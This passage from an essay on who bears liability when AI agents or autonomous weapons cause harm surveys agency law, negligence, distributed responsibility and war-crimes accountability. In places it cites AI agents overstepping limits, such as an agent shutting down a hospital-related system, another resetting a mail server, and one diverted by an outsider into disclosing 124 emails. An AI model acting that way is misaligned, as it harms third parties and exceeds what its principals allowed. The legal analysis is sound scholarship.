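The law professor David Vladeck raised a different doubt in his 2014 article *Machines Without Principals*. According to Huberman, Vladeck worries that the agency relationship may break down when a machine decides for itself to do something its programming did not specify. Huberman replies that employers can be liable for things they never told their employees to do, and even for things they forbade, since a forbidden act may just be a bad way of doing the job.

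This is a good answer for an agent that chooses a bad method, like the one that shut down a system while collecting records, but it is less convincing for an agent that abandons its task. If the agent had stopped collecting records and begun attacking a random bank, that would be hard to describe as a bad way of doing its job. A court using the risk-based approach would have to ask whether agents of this kind were known to abandon their tasks in this way.

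Cheong and colleagues object that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the agent and the user all shape what an AI agent does. They also argue that liability cannot deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. They add that courts have built the test for scope of employment around human failings. Drunkenness can be within that scope for a sailor but not for a truck driver, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for an AI agent.

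The objection about deterrence mostly fails, because respondeat superior puts pressure on the employer. Cheong and colleagues themselves accept that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. Their point about multiple controllers is much stronger. Courts already face a mild version of this problem when one company lends a worker to another and the court has to decide whose employee he was at the time. With an AI agent, the answer could depend on whether the fault lay in the model, the agent's software or the user's instructions, and someone outside the chain may be unable to tell which it was.

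The objection about scope depends on which test a court uses. Cheong and colleagues mention an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. A court could ask whether such overreaction is a characteristic risk of giving an agent that much power over a server, and the answer would probably be yes. A test based on whether the agent intended to serve its user would make no sense here.

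The same approach would help when an outsider diverts an agent. In another of their examples, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after an outsider presented the request as urgent. The agent was serving the outsider, as an employee on a frolic serves himself. But agents' vulnerability to such requests is well known, so Huberman's approach would probably still make whoever deployed the agent liable. If a court treated the outsider as a hacker, Lior's approach would make the designer liable instead.

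### Finding a tort without a duty of care

Negligence means failing in a duty to take care towards others, and software has no such duty. If an agent cannot be negligent, its employer cannot be liable for its negligence.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that because AI agents have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards, and that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce the care people owe. A court would compare what the agent did with what a reasonable person would have done. If the agent fell short, the people responsible for it would pay.

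Tort law already judges people mostly by their conduct. A driver who tries his best but misses a stop sign is still negligent. For Huberman, a self-driving car that misses the sign and hits a pedestrian has also acted negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign. He also discusses law professor Ryan Abbott's example of a crane operator who misjudges where to put a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. If a computer operating the crane makes the same mistake, the law now treats it as a question of whether the product was defective. Abbott would judge the computer by the same standard as the human operator.

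The objective standard makes the victim's task much easier because she has to prove only what the agent did and that a careful person would not have done it. She does not need an expert to find the fault inside a model, or a record of what the hidden principal wanted.

The standard is harder to apply to work that no person does. Cheong and colleagues point out that human professions have licensing exams, codes of conduct and decades of malpractice cases from which to judge competence, while AI agents have only benchmarks, which rank models but do not define acceptable conduct. A competent technician is a good comparison for an agent copying files from a network, but it is less clear what a reasonable person would do when coordinating hundreds of sub-agents within a few seconds. The standard also helps less with torts such as fraud, for which a victim normally has to prove a dishonest state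 of mind.

### Whether ordinary tort law is enough

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that any of this requires a new theory. He argues that legal scholars have exaggerated how disruptive AI is, and that in most respects it resembles the products courts already deal with. It can be hard to prove that an AI system caused an injury, but courts have found ways to handle the similar difficulty of proving that a doctor's mistake caused a patient's decline. He proposes specific adjustments, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States, this would make it easier to hold the developer liable without proof of carelessness. He accepts that very complex systems, and those that largely benefit people other than their users, present harder problems.

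Ordinary negligence also applies to the people who use agents. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) write that a principal can be liable for negligent selection if he fails to check whether an agent is suitable for a task, and for negligent supervision if he fails to monitor it properly. They suggest that if an AI agent picks other agents to help, the principal's failure is more likely to be negligent supervision. These claims concern the principal's own carelessness, so the victim does not have to show that software can be an employee or commit a tort.

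Herbosch's view is persuasive for most accidents in which the user was careless or the product was defective. It doesn't cover cases where a careful user's sound product still does harm. Respondeat superior would make that user pay even though negligence would not. This gap should shrink as people learn how agents fail, because ignoring a well-known danger is careless, but it will remain as long as agents can still surprise careful users.

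### The law in December 2026

Courts and legislators have mostly extended existing rules to AI and have not treated software as an employee.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced fare after he had travelled. The Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found the airline itself negligent for not taking reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision helps claimants against a business that puts its name on an AI system, but not against someone who remains anonymous.

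Mobley v. Workday is a US lawsuit by a job applicant who says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, was an agent of the employers who used the software. If the claim succeeds, Workday will have to pay, and other victims could use the same theory to sue a vendor without suing every employer. But the theory depends on discrimination statutes that cover employers' agents, so it is of little use to someone injured by an ordinary tort.

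California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute does not create a new claim or specify who pays. When the principal is unknown, it helps only by stopping the known defendants from blaming the AI system, and they can still blame the missing principal.

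The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English private law applies to new technology, published a non-binding legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. It takes the orthodox English view that AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable itself and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Victims have to rely mainly on negligence claims against the people who develop, supply or use it. This approach rules out Huberman's theory in England unless Parliament or the courts change the law, and gives victims no substitute for a principal they cannot find.

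The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does more for victims. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for deaths, injuries and some other losses that a defect causes, even if they were not careless. Cheong and colleagues note that the directive includes presumptions that help claimants who lack technical information. A victim does not need to know who was using the product. If she cannot identify a responsible manufacturer or importer in the EU, she can ask the distributor, who may be liable if it does not name one within a month. This resembles the old rule that binds an agent whose principal is unidentified. But she still has to establish a defect, and an AI agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions may not have one.

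The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would likewise treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. The bill would make developers easier to sue, but it would not identify a hidden user.

One recent US decision could make it harder to sue vendors. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shops for its users, under the federal computer crime statute. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, explains that an appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity in August 2026 because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court relied on the agent running on the user's own machine, and left open what would happen if a provider had more control. Wu would ask whose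 task the agent was carrying out. That makes sense for shopping, but if courts applied the same test to torts, it would point the victim to a user she may be unable to find instead of a company she can name.

### Where the contractor breaks the chain

In the hospital case, the contractor is the easiest person to sue. Under current law the AI agent is his tool, so patients would sue him for his own conduct. If he knew he had no right to enter the supplier's network, he has already committed a wrong, and a court may well hold him liable for consequences he did not expect. If he believed he had permission, the patients would have to prove carelessness. They might argue that he let the agent switch systems off when it only needed to read files.

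Under Huberman's theory, the plaintiffs would not need to prove that the contractor was careless. A competent technician told to copy records would not have shut down a scheduling system, and damage to nearby systems is a characteristic risk of sending an agent into someone else's network. The contractor would be liable if the court decided that he, rather than the model's maker, had deployed the agent.

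The client is harder to hold liable. The contractor uses his own account and tools, decides how to get the records, and works for a fee. These are signs of an independent contractor, and Gabison and Xian confirm that hiring one does not trigger vicarious liability. So even if the police identified the client, the client would probably not have to pay under respondeat superior.

The result might be different if the client had directed the work closely, for instance by choosing the tools and approving each step in a chat. The contractor might then count as an employee, whatever their agreement called him. Lior's control test points to the contractor, while her other test, which asks who sent the agent on its task, could lead past him to the client. She prefers the control test, so under her theory, too, liability would probably stop at the contractor.

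The patients could also try to show that the client was personally at fault. Someone who hires a contractor to break into a network is liable for the break-in, and someone who hires a contractor without checking his methods may be liable for negligent selection. But the patients would then have to prove what the client asked for, knew or failed to check, and respondeat superior was attractive because it made that proof unnecessary.

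A principal who wants to avoid liability therefore has good reason to pay for results and leave the methods to someone else, which also keeps him out of the agent's records. Companies use contractors for many legitimate reasons, and the law protects the companies because making every customer answer for a tradesman's mistakes would be unfair. A hidden client gets the same protection, even if he chose the arrangement to stay hidden.

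Whether the patients are paid then depends largely on the contractor's finances. If he is solvent, they may hardly care who the client was. Liability insurance may not help, because policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which could include the break-in. If he works alone and has no savings, respondeat superior makes him liable for what the agent did, but he has no more money to pay the patients than the agent does.

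## Sharing responsibility among everyone in the chain

If the contractor has no money and nobody can find his client, the patients will look to everyone else who had a part in the shutdown for compensation. A vendor hosted the model, another company may have written the sub-agent, and the hospital's supplier ran a scheduling system that an intruder could switch off. The harm depended on all of them. On the distributed view, they may all have to answer for it, even if none of them did anything wrong on its own.

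### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government decision when so many contribute to it in so many ways. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official had helped to cause the outcome and had done so willingly. The official could then offer excuses, such as ignorance, and others could judge how far those excuses reduced the official's responsibility.

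In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, some of whom died. Programming errors, the removal of hardware safety locks, poor testing and a slow response to the first accidents all contributed. Nissenbaum thought accountability also suffered because people accepted bugs as inevitable, blamed the computer, and let software companies own their products without accepting liability for them.

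The people in these examples mostly worked for organisations with staff lists and files. In the hospital case, the contributors may never have heard of one another. Examining them one by one, as Thompson suggests, would take a long time, and investigators may never find some of them.

### Responsible by default

The philosopher Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, reverses Thompson's order. He holds everyone responsible first and hears the excuses afterwards.

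He is interested in harms that result from acts that are harmless in themselves. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob means to do another, and their acts together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that either of them meant the disaster. Anyone who looks only for bad intentions will therefore find nobody to hold responsible. Floridi suggests starting instead with the people or surroundings affected, and asking whether they are better or worse off. His procedure has five steps:

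1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Map the network of people, organisations and programs that caused it.
3. Hold every member of the network fully and equally responsible by default, whatever they intended.
4. Change how the members behave, so that the outcome improves.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The model for the third and fourth steps is back propagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks. They measure the error in a network's output, then work backwards through the network, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. A society makes the corresponding adjustments through laws, codes of conduct and incentives.

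Members can rebut the presumption. A member who shows that he had no part in the outcome bears no responsibility, and others may bear only partial responsibility. Floridi illustrates this with two Dutch Supreme Court rulings. Dutch law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the court held all three riders fully responsible, including the two whom the third had joined, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat moored alongside three others where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the others to move.

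Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair to hold people responsible for harm they neither intended nor caused carelessly. But he thinks it is less unfair if everyone knows in advance that they will be held responsible, because then they can restrain themselves and one another. His aim is to prevent harm, and he doesn't think the people he holds responsible necessarily deserve blame or punishment.

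A hidden client who expects never to be found will ignore the threat of being held responsible, but the people he depends on may take it seriously. A contractor who knows he will be held responsible for the whole outcome has a reason to turn down anonymous clients, and a vendor in the same position has a reason to ask who its customers are.

The procedure is vaguer about where the network ends. The shutdown also depended on the company that supplied the contractor's electricity and on volunteers who wrote free software years earlier. Floridi leaves the choice of a theory of causation to later work, so these people would have to rely on the rebuttal stage. But they can't truthfully say they had no causal role.

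In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener proposes a narrower test, under which a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and an assurance that he took care. By the same test, the vendor probably owes the patients an explanation, because its business is to run models that people use as agents. The electricity company doesn't, because guarding against misbehaving software isn't part of its job.

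### Commanders, political leaders and developers

*Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) applies the distributed view to war in reply to Sparrow, who thought nobody could justly answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Schulzke points out that armies already distribute responsibility. Decision makers at each level limit what those below them may do, so no soldier is fully autonomous. If a weapon operates inside the same hierarchy, the people who set its limits, including its creators and its civilian and military superiors, can answer for its actions.

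Suppose a national army's drones had hit the market. The political leaders would answer for approving a weapon that mistakes market stalls for barracks, the developers for building it, and the officer for using it so near civilians. Each would answer for their own decision, so nobody would have to prove that any of them controlled the particular strike.

How well shared responsibility works depends on how real hierarchies behave. In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to the institutions involved, and that the incentives of people along the chain of command undermine proposals for assigning responsibility. For example, a minister who approved a faulty weapon may also influence the inquiry into it. Schulzke's argument also assumes a single organisation, but a militia and the unnamed foreigner who gives it coordinates do not form one.

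### How courts divide the bill

Courts have long spread responsibility among several wrongdoers. They are stricter than Floridi about whom they include, since a defendant must normally have committed a tort or sold a defective product, not merely caused the harm.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share, so the choice between the two rules matters most when one party is missing.

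For example, an AI agent might cause $1 million of damage, and a court might assign 60 percent of the responsibility to an operator nobody ever finds, 30 percent to the company that offered the agent as an online service, and 10 percent to the developer of the model.

| Rule | Deploying company pays | Developer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
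| Joint and several | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | $1 million in total |
| Missing share reallocated | $750,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |

The victim therefore loses $600,000 under several-only liability. Under joint liability she loses nothing, but if the company is bankrupt, the developer might have to pay the full $1 million despite bearing only a tenth of the responsibility. Reallocation divides the operator's share between the other two in proportion to their own shares. The company had 30 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so it pays three quarters of the total and the developer pays a quarter.

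US states use different versions of these rules, and many have restricted joint liability since the 1980s. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share for pain and suffering. States also differ on whether a jury may assign a share of responsibility to an unidentified person. If it may, and each defendant pays only its own share, the known defendants will want to blame the missing operator as much as they can. With damages of $1 million, each percentage point they shift onto the operator saves them $10,000 and costs the victim the same amount.

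The American Law Institute recommends an exception that could help victims of intruders. Under it, someone liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional tort would also pay the intentional wrongdoer's share.

All of this depends on a court being able to work out the percentages, and Srinivasan points out that it has no basis for doing so without a record of what passed between the agents. Product liability law doesn't solve the problem, because its rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas a coordinating agent chooses its sub-agents as it works. One of her suggestions is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer can prove otherwise. This would give the victim a defendant even if nobody could reconstruct the chain, though it may be harsh on a developer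 whose agent picked a sub-agent with a good track record.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose code comes from so many contributors worldwide that it may be practically impossible to hold any of them liable. It borrows a solution from maritime law. When a shipowner is out of reach, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and the court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds. This could work for an agent that earns and holds money, but the hospital patients would recover only what was left of the contractor's budget.

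### Making the defendants explain

Sometimes a victim knows that one of several people harmed her but can't show which, because only those people could know what happened. Courts have occasionally responded by shifting the burden of proof to the defendants, and three California cases show how.

In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shotgun pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his, and held both liable because neither could.

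In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), a patient went into hospital to have his appendix out and woke up with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he couldn't say who had hurt him or how. The court let him proceed against all the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, and expected them to explain what had happened.

Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980) went further. The plaintiff developed a tumour years after her mother took DES, a drug that many companies sold to prevent miscarriage, and she couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills. In 1988 the same court confirmed that each company owed only its own share, so plaintiffs couldn't recover the shares of companies missing from the case.

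A victim of an AI agent resembles the unconscious patient, since the vendor and the other companies hold the records and she has none. But the courts' reasons don't easily apply to AI agents. Both hunters were careless, and both were in court. The doctors and nurses had taken charge of the patient, but a model vendor hasn't taken charge of anyone in the hospital. Every company's DES pills were made to the same formula, so market share was a fair measure of the risk each had created. AI models differ in how often they act destructively, and the vendor with the most customers may have the safest model.

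Ybarra's case is still the most useful of the three, because it gave the people with the evidence a reason to produce it. A court could limit the rule to companies that ran part of the agent's task and could have kept records of it. A company that produced a complete record would then have a good chance of clearing itself, while one that kept no records could be held liable.

### Tracing fault through the agent

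Even if the companies produce their records, a court has to decide what those records show about anyone's fault. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for doing this. In its main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot sets up a group of sub-agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool, so the agent's independence protects them both.

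Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine three features of the agent as evidence about the people behind it:

- **Goal-directedness**, meaning what the agent's designers and users set it to pursue, is evidence of what those people intended.
- **Predictive processing**, which includes any risks the system itself calculated or logged, is evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- **Safety architecture**, such as filters, human approval and limits on creating sub-agents, is evidence of how much care they took.

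They call this a legal fiction. It lets a court discuss the agent's goals and predictions without treating it as a person or as guilty.

For the third feature they use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who held in 1947 that omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that making an agent ask a human before shutting down any system would cost its developer $5,000, and that without this step there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000, which is more than the step would cost, so omitting it is negligent. The agent's risk estimates could supply the probability, which is usually the hardest number to find. Good safeguards would count in the developer's favour.

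Mukherjee and Chang then attach these three kinds of evidence to the AI systems in a diagram, the Operational Agency Graph, which maps how people, organisations and AI systems affected one another. Lawyers have drawn causal diagrams for more than a century, but according to Mukherjee and Chang those diagrams treat everything in them as either a responsible person or a passive object, and an AI agent is neither. With the graph, a court can trace the harm back to an AI system, examine how it worked, and continue to the developer, the company that adapted the model, the company that deployed it or the user.

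The method leaves factual causation and damages to the ordinary rules, so the victim still has to prove that the agent's act caused her loss. The goals, risk logs and filters that a court examines under this method provide plenty of evidence about the companies that made and deployed an agent, but little about a client who gave his instructions to a contractor over the phone. A court that relied on them too heavily might assign the companies part of the client's share of responsibility.

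### Everybody's responsibility and nobody's

A common objection to sharing responsibility is that everyone can escape it by blaming the others. Floridi shares this worry, so he holds everyone involved fully responsible by default, instead of assigning each person a fraction. He argues that the more people can be held responsible for a harm, the more likely it is that one of them will call for caution.

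Kiener makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility is not "cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same victim and either bullet would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death. Kiener thinks a smaller contribution may weaken a person's duty to explain herself but doesn't remove it.

Kiener admits that sharing responsibility this widely creates a practical problem. Nobody has the means to hold hundreds of engineers, testers, managers and users to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Joint and several liability partly solves this by letting the victim choose one defendant, who then has to pursue the others. A company, rather than an injured patient, then bears the cost of finding them, though this is still hard on the company if the others have disappeared. Kiener suggests that people can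 also volunteer to take responsibility, which makes it fair to hold them to it. A vendor could do this by promising in advance to compensate anyone injured by agents on its service.

Floridi also concedes that his rule may make people too cautious. Some might refuse to take part in useful projects, and the careful members of a network might end up protecting the reckless ones. He recommends incentives and something like insurance to counter this and would still hold reckless members individually responsible.

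### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, in which one person who had little control gets all the blame. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company that built it.

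In 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators criticised both the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's weak safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She bore some responsibility because she had some control over the car, but she was the only one who faced a criminal charge.

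Defenders of distributed responsibility can reply that their view is the remedy, because it requires investigators to look beyond the nearest human. The Dutch boats case supports them, since the court considered who could most easily have put things right. But the rebuttal stage favours people with lawyers and good records. Floridi notes that a successful executive can defy a boss more easily than a junior employee can. The risk of unfair blame is greater when the principal is hidden, because the nearest human may be the only person anyone can name.

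### Why guilt doesn't divide

A court can easily divide damages among several defendants, but in a murder case it must find each defendant guilty or not guilty, based on what that person did and knew. If ten people each knew one harmless fact, the prosecution can't combine the facts and convict them all as if each person had known all ten.

US courts have sometimes combined what a company's different employees knew and treated it as the company's knowledge, as in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. Mukherjee and Chang cite the case as a model for inferring a developer's fault from its technical records. But the approach applies to a single organisation that can itself be a defendant, and a chain of unrelated companies is not one.

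Floridi can accept the objection because he separates his kind of responsibility from punishment. Kiener likewise leaves the question of blame open until an inquiry finds someone at fault. Investigators can use the distributed view to decide whom to question, but not as a substitute for proof of an individual's guilt.

### The patients and the families

In the hospital case, Floridi's network includes the client, the contractor, the vendor, the developers of the model and the sub-agent, and the hospital's supplier. If the break-in was a crime, the contractor alone is responsible for it, and the network shares responsibility for the shutdown that followed. All the known members would have to explain their actions. The vendor might show that nothing in the agent's requests looked suspicious, while the supplier might struggle to explain why a stranger's software could turn off a system that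 patients relied on. Each could then make a repeat less likely, for example by requiring a person to confirm any shutdown.

The patients would get explanations this way, but to get money they would have to prove a tort or a defect. The supplier may be their best hope if it owed them a duty to secure the system and didn't. Under joint liability, it might have to pay all the damages. Where liability is several-only, the patients would need the American Law Institute's exception, and the supplier could argue that the exception doesn't apply because nobody intended the shutdown. Without the exception, the patients would lose any share the jury assigned to the client, and they would also lose the contractor's share if he couldn't pay it.

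The families in the market case have less to gain from rules on sharing damages, because courts in several countries, including the United States, bar many claims that arise from combat. The distributed view is more useful to them as a guide for an inquiry, which would cover the officer, the liaison, the drones' developers and whoever supplied the drones to the militia. Without such an inquiry, the officer could easily become the moral crumple zone, because he is the only person the witnesses can name.

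The officer may deserve some of the blame for acting on a stranger's coordinates. If officers in his position expected to answer for the result no matter who picked the target, they would have a strong reason to check the coordinates first.

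## Those who say no doctrine can close the gap, and those who say there is none

Suppose the officer in the market case did check the coordinates. They were for a real barracks, and he launched the drones in good faith, but the software targeted the market anyway. Probably nobody has committed a crime, and the families have no one to punish under any of the theories so far.

Human Rights Watch wants autonomous weapons banned, partly because such cases could arise. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller replies that soldiers already kill civilians by mistake and that criminal law punishes nobody for it. Rebecca Crootof, also a law professor, would rely less on criminal law and make States pay.

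### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, concerns weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It considers everyone a victim might want to hold responsible and concludes that nearly all of them would escape liability.

The weapon can't be a defendant because it has no intentions, punishment would mean nothing to it, and international courts generally try only human beings. The person who deployed it would usually be guilty only if he meant it to commit a crime or knew it would. Even then, the operator and the programmer could each claim the other gave the fatal instruction.

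On command responsibility, Human Rights Watch agrees with Spadaro that a machine cannot commit the underlying crime, and adds that it is unclear what would put a commander on notice. If one drone attacks civilians, the commander might have notice about that drone only or about every drone running the same software. It is also unclear whether a failure to tell civilians from fighters should warn him that the drones may misjudge how much civilian harm an attack would justify. Until he has some warning, neither he nor anyone below him is liable. A court can punish a human soldier for his first crime, but a drone could repeat its error until someone had a duty to stop it.

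Immunity can block lawsuits. The US government lets people sue it for many torts, but not over policy decisions, combat in wartime or events in foreign countries. Its weapons manufacturers share the immunity for combat. They are also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a danger it knew about.

A family that got past these rules would still have to prove that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death would not prove this, because the law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. The family might also have no safer weapon of the same kind to compare it with.

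A no-fault scheme, like those that compensate people injured by vaccines, would avoid these difficulties. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would accept one. It also argues that compensation alone would not deter anyone or recognise that somebody wronged the victim.

It therefore wants a treaty banning the weapons, as does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it helped to found. It rejects the compromise of allowing them only where there are no civilians. Even generally responsible armies used cluster munitions widely in populated areas, though supporters used to say that armies could use them lawfully against a lone target in a desert.

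Much of this legal analysis is sound, and it matches what the tribunals have required of human superiors. The inference from it to a ban is weaker. Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be relatively easy to hold the State using the weapon responsible, but sets this aside because it wants individuals to be held responsible. It also says little about how often individuals are held responsible for civilian deaths now.

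### The ambulance and the tank

Heller (2023), who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that machines cannot be criminals and that command responsibility does not cover them. But he denies that this counts against autonomous weapons, because he argues that a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the one that exists when humans fight.

A soldier who fires on a Red Cross ambulance because he mistakes it for a tank has not committed a war crime, however careless he was, and his commander is not liable either. Such errors are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, though another attributes half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it.

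He also thinks that having many people involved can help prosecutors. Suppose a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known it could make this mistake, while the programmer who tested it knew. The officer would then be innocent, but a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, and one guilty person is enough to close the gap.

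Human Rights Watch calls an attack a "criminal act" if it would be a crime when done with intent, which invites comparison between the machine and a soldier who murders. Heller instead compares the machine with a soldier who makes a mistake. His comparison fits the market case better, because drones that mistake a market for a barracks have made an error much like one a tired gunner might make.

It fits less well when the machine does something no honest soldier would do. Sparrow's imaginary aircraft bombed soldiers who had clearly surrendered, and a pilot who did that would be a murderer. Heller could answer that human soldiers commit such murders too, so the issue is whether machines would kill fewer people. But fewer deaths will not satisfy someone who thinks each victim is owed a person to hold responsible.

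Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, treats how often machines would err as a factual question. He says a State may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon would obey the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in some combat at sea and in the air, but thinks that in close fighting in dense cities they may take decades to meet it, or may never do so. He says he would join the campaign for a ban if machines could not do better than people. By his standard, a crowded market is one of the hardest places to justify using the drones.

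Some critics raise an objection that better results would not answer. In a passage that Heller quotes from *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that machines "lack a conception of the value of life". Heller asks why a human understanding of death should make war less violent, given how many civilians humans have killed deliberately.

The law professor Chris Jenks tests the same intuition in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. A commander orders two identical strikes, one by a crewed system and one by an uncrewed system that uses AI. Each system mistakes a school for an enemy command post. Jenks asks whether the same mistake could be reasonable for a human but unreasonable for a machine, and says that people who think so should explain why.

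One possible reason is that every copy of the software may share the fault, while one pilot's mistake is little evidence about the next pilot. That is a good reason to ground the whole fleet after the first strike on a school, but it does not make anyone guilty of that strike. Jenks thinks the commander may be criminally responsible for what either system does if he sends both out again knowing what happened.

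Jenks also points out that before the commander receives the software, other people decide how much risk it will tolerate. He mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn to hold the officials who test and buy a weapon criminally liable if they should have known of a danger and failed to limit it. The proposal would cover people whom the ordinary rules miss, but only for dangers that somebody could have foreseen.

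### Twenty seconds per target

Heller's comparison depends on being able to tell a machine's mistakes from a human's. Bo argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that this is often impossible in practice, because armies mostly use AI to assist people, not replace them.

Her main example is Lavender, the Israeli targeting software. One source told the magazine +972 that staff would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If the target was a civilian, the engineers who chose the data and assumptions, the software that picked the name, and the officer who approved it all contributed to the error. Calling this either a human error or a machine error would hide most of what went wrong.

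Bo adds that there are no good statistics on how often soldiers pick the wrong target, so the comparison with machines is missing the human error rate. Heller answers that psychologists have studied human judgement under stress extensively, and that some forces, such as Ukraine's, do use autonomous drones in place of people. He accepts that people tend to trust machines too much, but says this does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that people can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right.

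He argues persuasively that the comparison is sometimes possible. It is much harder for a system like Lavender, because the army would have to know how the same officers would have chosen targets without it, and how many they would have chosen.

Bo also objects that Heller treats the existing gap as inevitable. She agrees that it exists, but blames it on laws that focus on intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that mistakes are unavoidable. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The person who prepared the target felt pressure to keep the casualty estimate low, while the commander relied on what seemed to be good information. If armies add AI to this process, there will be more people and more steps to blame.

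She therefore wants lawyers to rethink the basic elements of war crimes. She expects prosecutions to depend more on failures to supervise, and on whether people could foresee the risk of harm they did not intend. She also warns against simply convicting the nearest operator.

Heller's 2025 article defends the comparison but does not address this argument about accountability. The two positions are compatible up to a point, and both may be right, since Bo's view that the present gap is too large does not contradict Heller's view that a gap no larger than the present one is no reason to ban a weapon.

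### A captain asleep in her cabin

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further than Heller and says that AI creates no gap of its own and that any gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice".

Filler would treat commanders who use AI the way the US Navy treats ship captains. The navy removes a captain from command if her ship is in a negligent collision while she is asleep, because she is responsible for building a crew that can act properly without her. Filler argues that a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable should not be allowed to hand lethal decisions to it. He also argues that armed forces should deploy a system only if they can show who answers for what: developers for limitations they could foresee, operators for how they use it, and commanders for authorising it.

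Filler also distinguishes reconstructing a decision from holding someone to account for it. A good log shows what the system considered and which options it rejected, often in more detail than a soldier could remember. But the log is only evidence, and somebody still has to use it to hold a person to account.

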